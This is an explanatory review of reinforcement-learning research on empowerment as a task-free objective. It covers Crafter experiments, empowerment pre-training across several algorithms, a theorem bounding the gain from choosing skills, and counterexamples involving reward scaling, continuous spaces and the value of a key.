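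After a billion steps, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of Crafter's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. In one run, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Skills that started from there went on to collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. The total therefore includes achievements from both policies and doesn't directly measure how well the agent finds empowered states. Crafter is also far too large for an exact map, so nobody can check whether the agent prefers the right states. But seeking and skill learning depended on each other. When the researchers trained the two from the same starting states, without switching between them, the seeking policy collected few achievements.

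Ji and colleagues ran into the same exploration difficulty seen in 2016. For the estimate to be a proper lower bound on empowerment, the reward for a skill must include a correction that depends on the place reached but not on which skill the agent is using. They found that this correction discourages exploration. Agents trained without it unlocked more than nine achievements, but the quantity they maximised no longer estimated empowerment. Agents trained with the full correction throughout unlocked far fewer. The researchers therefore left the correction out for the first 30 per cent of training, to let the agent explore, and phased it in over the next 50 per cent.

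The agent also had help that an animal or a robot in a real maze wouldn't have. It had no map of Crafter, but to train the guesser, the program copied the game at the moment of the switch and could return to exactly that state repeatedly to try out new skills. This took almost as many simulated steps as the agent's own experience, and the researchers left those steps out of the reported total.

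## Does keeping options open help with tasks set later?

Salge and colleagues begin their survey with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They think people similarly prefer to be rich, healthy and free because these states prepare them for needs they can't yet foresee.

Salge and colleagues' "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" holds that an artificial agent that seeks empowerment without a task will behave in ways that help with a range of goals. They present this as a motivation for research, not an established result. A clear exception they name is that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. They leave open when maximising empowerment would help with a task set later.

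In the nine-cell corridor, keeping options open by waiting in the middle helps if the next task is to reach a cell picked at random. An agent in the middle needs 2.2 moves on average, compared with 4 for an agent at either end. But if every task is at the left end, the agent in the middle always needs 4 moves, while one waiting at the left end needs none.

A fair test therefore needs tasks that the experimenter chose without regard to empowerment, including some in dead ends. It should also compare empowerment-seeking agents with agents that spent the same time preparing in another way, because almost any practice in a maze might help.

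### Practising before the goal is known

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider and colleagues tested whether an agent learns to reach a goal faster if it is first trained to seek empowerment. They calculated the empowerment of every cell from the grid's rules and trained an agent with these values as its reward. Then they replaced the reward with one for reaching a goal cell and kept training the same network. The comparison agents learned the goal task with no earlier training.

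They tried five learning algorithms. REINFORCE, the simplest, makes the actions in a run more likely when that run earns a high reward. A variant of REINFORCE subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, to make learning less erratic. An actor-critic agent also learns the value of each state and updates it step by step. PPO is a more elaborate actor-critic method. DQN learns the value of each action from stored experience.

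| Algorithm | What the agent observes | Goal | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Its own cell | One per training run | Faster learning |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Its own cell | One per training run | Faster learning, by at least as much |
| Actor-critic | Its own cell | One per training run | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | An image showing agent and goal | New random goal each episode | No clear benefit or harm |
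| DQN | An image showing agent and goal | New random goal each episode | Faster learning and a better final result, but a minor difference |

For each of the first three algorithms, the researchers trained agents on every possible goal in the grid, 835 runs in all. They show the results only as learning curves and give no figures for how many steps pre-training saved. For DQN, they describe a real improvement in the text but call the difference comparatively minor in the caption to the curves.

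With REINFORCE, practice on empowerment sped up later learning at every horizon tested, as did practice on discounted empowerment. Practice on 5-step empowerment also helped in a noisy grid, where one move in five slipped to the left or right of the intended direction.

Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training stabilizes learning, so it adds little to algorithms like PPO and DQN that already have ways to stabilize it. That may be right, but those two algorithms were also tested with different observations and on a different kind of task. An agent that can see a new goal in each episode has to learn a general rule for reaching goals, and a habit of walking to the most empowered cell may not help much with that. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

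The comparison also favours the pre-trained agents. A REINFORCE agent had 16 million steps of pre-training before it started on its goal, while the comparison agent had none. Pre-training on novelty-seeking or random goals might have helped just as much, but the researchers didn't test either. They also averaged the results over all goals, so the curves don't show whether pre-training slowed learning when the goal was in a dead end.

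Schneider and colleagues compared two ways of using empowerment. Some agents learned to seek empowered states, while others copied the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity in each state. Both learned their goals faster than agents without pre-training, and those that sought empowered states were the fastest. This fits poorly with the paper's theoretical argument, which favours copying. The argument is that the copied policy leads, on average, to an outcome at the centre of everything the agent can bring about, so it should be able to adapt in any direction. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this argument comes from work on skills and may not apply to ordinary actions.

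Massari and colleagues, by contrast, gave the agent an empowerment-inspired reward while it was learning the task. Their mixed results therefore apply to exploration during a task rather than preparation for later tasks.

### A guaranteed gain from choosing a skill

Ji and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which also contains the theorem about the radius of what an agent can reach. Their agent already has a set of skills, or reactive policies. It learns how much reward each state carries and picks the skill that earns the most on average.

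The rewards are random. Each state's reward comes independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so no state is better than another in advance. An agent that had to pick a skill before learning the rewards would expect to earn nothing. Its average earnings when it picks afterwards are therefore the gain from having a choice:

$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \sum_s p_z(s)\,r(s)\Big]$$

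Here $p_z(s)$ is the probability that skill z has the agent in state s when the random clock stops. The theorem gives a minimum for this gain:

$$J(s_0) \ \ge\ \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

The mutual information in this formula is in nats, which use natural logarithms. The guarantee is equivalent to about 0.34 units of reward per bit. Empowerment is the mutual information of the best set of skills, so an agent with those skills is guaranteed a larger gain in a more empowered state.

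The proof compares each skill with the average of all the skills. An agent that can choose does at least as well as the better of the two. Neither has an advantage in advance, so choosing between them gains half the average size of the gap in their rewards. The gap tends to be large when the skill leads to very different places from the average. With N states, and $\bar p$ for the average occupancy of the skills, this difference is

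$$d_z = \sqrt{N\sum_s \big(p_z(s)-\bar p(s)\big)^2}$$

and the gain is at least $d_z/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for every skill. The rest of the proof shows that the mutual information can't exceed c times the typical size of $d_z$. Skills that transmit a lot of information must therefore lead to clearly different places, and random rewards will usually favour some of those places over others.

The factor N appears because Ji and colleagues give each reward a variance equal to the number of states, so that the result doesn't depend on how finely the map is divided into states. If every state were split into two identical halves, each with its own reward of the original variance, these rewards would partly cancel out, and the choice of skill would seem to matter less.

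An agent that can reliably reach either of two final states has 1 bit of empowerment. The theorem guarantees a gain of 0.34, and the actual gain is 0.80. With 100 final states, the agent has 6.64 bits, the guaranteed gain is 2.3, and the actual gain is about 25. The guarantee is most informative when the agent has firm control over a few outcomes, as Ji and colleagues also found in two sets of small test worlds.

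This theorem is the most precise support for the hypothesis so far, but it covers only later tasks in which the agent chooses a skill once and sticks to it until time runs out. A cell above three pits, like L in the earlier example, can therefore score well by this standard. The theorem also does not count what the agent gives up to reach an empowered state before the task arrives.

Turner and colleagues had earlier proved a related result: under certain symmetry conditions, optimal policies for most reward functions favour keeping more options open.

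### Two clean outcomes or three blurred ones

A guaranteed minimum doesn't show which of two states is better preparation. Ji and colleagues give an example where empowerment picks the wrong one. From the first state, the agent can reach either of two final states with certainty. From the second, it can aim for any of three final states. It reaches the one it aims for with a probability of 23/30, and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. The formulas above give these values:

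| | Two clean outcomes | Three blurred outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the intended state | 100% | 77% |
| Empowerment in bits | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Average gain from choosing a skill | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An empowerment-seeking agent would wait in the first state, although it would earn more on average from the second. The best of three random rewards is usually higher than the best of two, and a 77 per cent chance of getting it preserves most of that advantage. Unreliable moves reduce the mutual information much more sharply, because the agent's position no longer shows for certain which skill it used, even when it arrives where it intended.

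The exact numbers depend on how the rewards are scaled. The variance equals the number of final states, so it is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If both states belonged to one world and all rewards had a variance of 1, the gains would be 0.56 and 0.55, and empowerment would pick the better state. But if the agent in the second state reached its target 80 per cent of the time, it would gain 0.59 with an empowerment of only 0.66 bits, and empowerment would again pick the worse state. The objection therefore still holds, but it requires slightly more reliable moves than in the published example.

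### When some states matter more than others

The theorem assumes that rewards are equally likely in every state, which is often untrue of real tasks. If food is always at the bottom of a dead end, for instance, an agent that waits at a crossing is in the wrong place. This is the exception that Salge and colleagues noted.

Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee can disappear completely. Suppose an agent can go to any of 100 final states, but each task gives the same reward in all of them. The rewards are still random because they change from task to task, but the agent's great control over where it ends up doesn't help it get more reward.

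More generally, the guarantee shrinks as the least variable part of the rewards varies less. If some difference between outcomes never affects the reward, the guarantee falls to zero, because the agent's skills might control only that difference. The agent may still gain a lot if its skills control something that affects the reward, but we can't tell from its empowerment whether they do.

An agent needs some information about its likely tasks to tell useful options from useless ones. Experimenters often supply this information when they decide which kinds of control count towards empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, for example, counted control over the agent's inventory in Crafter but not over its health.

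### Many options in a very small space

Empowerment also stops being a good guide in continuous worlds, where positions can be arbitrarily close together. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that researchers have mostly tested empowerment in small, finite environments, but suggests it could also suit lifelong learning in open-ended worlds by encouraging an agent to explore many possibilities while avoiding danger. The 2026 results are a reason to be cautious about this suggestion when those worlds are continuous.

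A robot that can reliably put its hand in any of 1,000 distinguishable positions has almost 10 bits of empowerment, even if all the positions are within a millimetre of one point. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the best and worst positions differ in reward by no more than 0.002 units, so the robot's choice of position has little effect on its reward.

Ji and colleagues prove that for any number of skills and any distance, however small, there is a world where all the skills lead to different places within that distance of one point. Empowerment can therefore grow without limit while the benefit for any smooth reward stays close to zero. Noisy sensors or movements would limit how many positions a real robot could tell apart, but it could still have many options that make no practical difference.

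A gridworld has a finite number of cells, but an agent's empowerment still depends on how finely the experimenter divides the space. Suppose two rooms have the same size and shape, but one is divided into 9 cells and the other into 900. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach any cell, its empowerment is 6.64 bits higher in the second room. The extra cells are real opportunities if each has its own unrelated reward, but most add almost nothing if nearby cells have nearly the same reward.

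### What is a key worth?

Tasks often depend on subgoals such as fetching a key. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Thomas Ringstrom and Paul Schrater propose "empowerment gain" as a way to value a subgoal before there is any reward for it. They compare two states that differ only in whether the agent has the key:

$$V(\text{key}) = \mathfrak{E}_n(s_{\text{with key}}) - \mathfrak{E}_n(s_{\text{without key}})$$

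All other conditions, such as the agent's position and thirst, stay the same. An agent can also judge a whole plan by comparing its empowerment at the end of the plan with its empowerment now.

Ringstrom and Schrater mapped the value of a key across a gridworld with a locked door. When they counted sequences of three ordinary steps, the key had value only near the door, because an agent farther away couldn't use it in time. They then replaced steps with options, each of which runs until it completes a subgoal or fails. A single option can take the agent across the map, so the key had value everywhere. Without the key, only one task was possible, so the agent had no choice and zero empowerment.

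This lets an agent value a tool even when there is nothing nearby to use it on, but the value depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose an agent is in a closed 3 by 3 room, in the middle cell along one wall. A locked door beside it leads into the middle of one side of a 5 by 5 hall, and the key is in a far corner of the room, three moves away. Picking up the key takes one more action, and the agent can never put it down.

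With a horizon of 2, the agent can reach 7 cells without the key and 11 with it, so having the key adds 0.65 bits of empowerment. With a horizon long enough to reach every accessible state, an agent that starts with the key can reach all 34 cells. An agent that starts without it can reach the same 34 states by fetching the key first, plus 9 more in which it has not picked up the key. The gain is now −0.34 bits, so the key appears to reduce the agent's options. If the agent could put the key back, the gain would be zero, because it could reach the same 43 states whether or not it started with the key.

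Empowerment gain measures how much the key adds to what the agent can do within the chosen number of steps. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to fetch the key and use it, already holding the key adds nothing to the count, even though it would save time on a task behind the door. The maps show the gain from having the key, but Ringstrom and Schrater don't report an experiment in which an agent fetched a key because of its empowerment gain and then did better on a task it hadn't known about.
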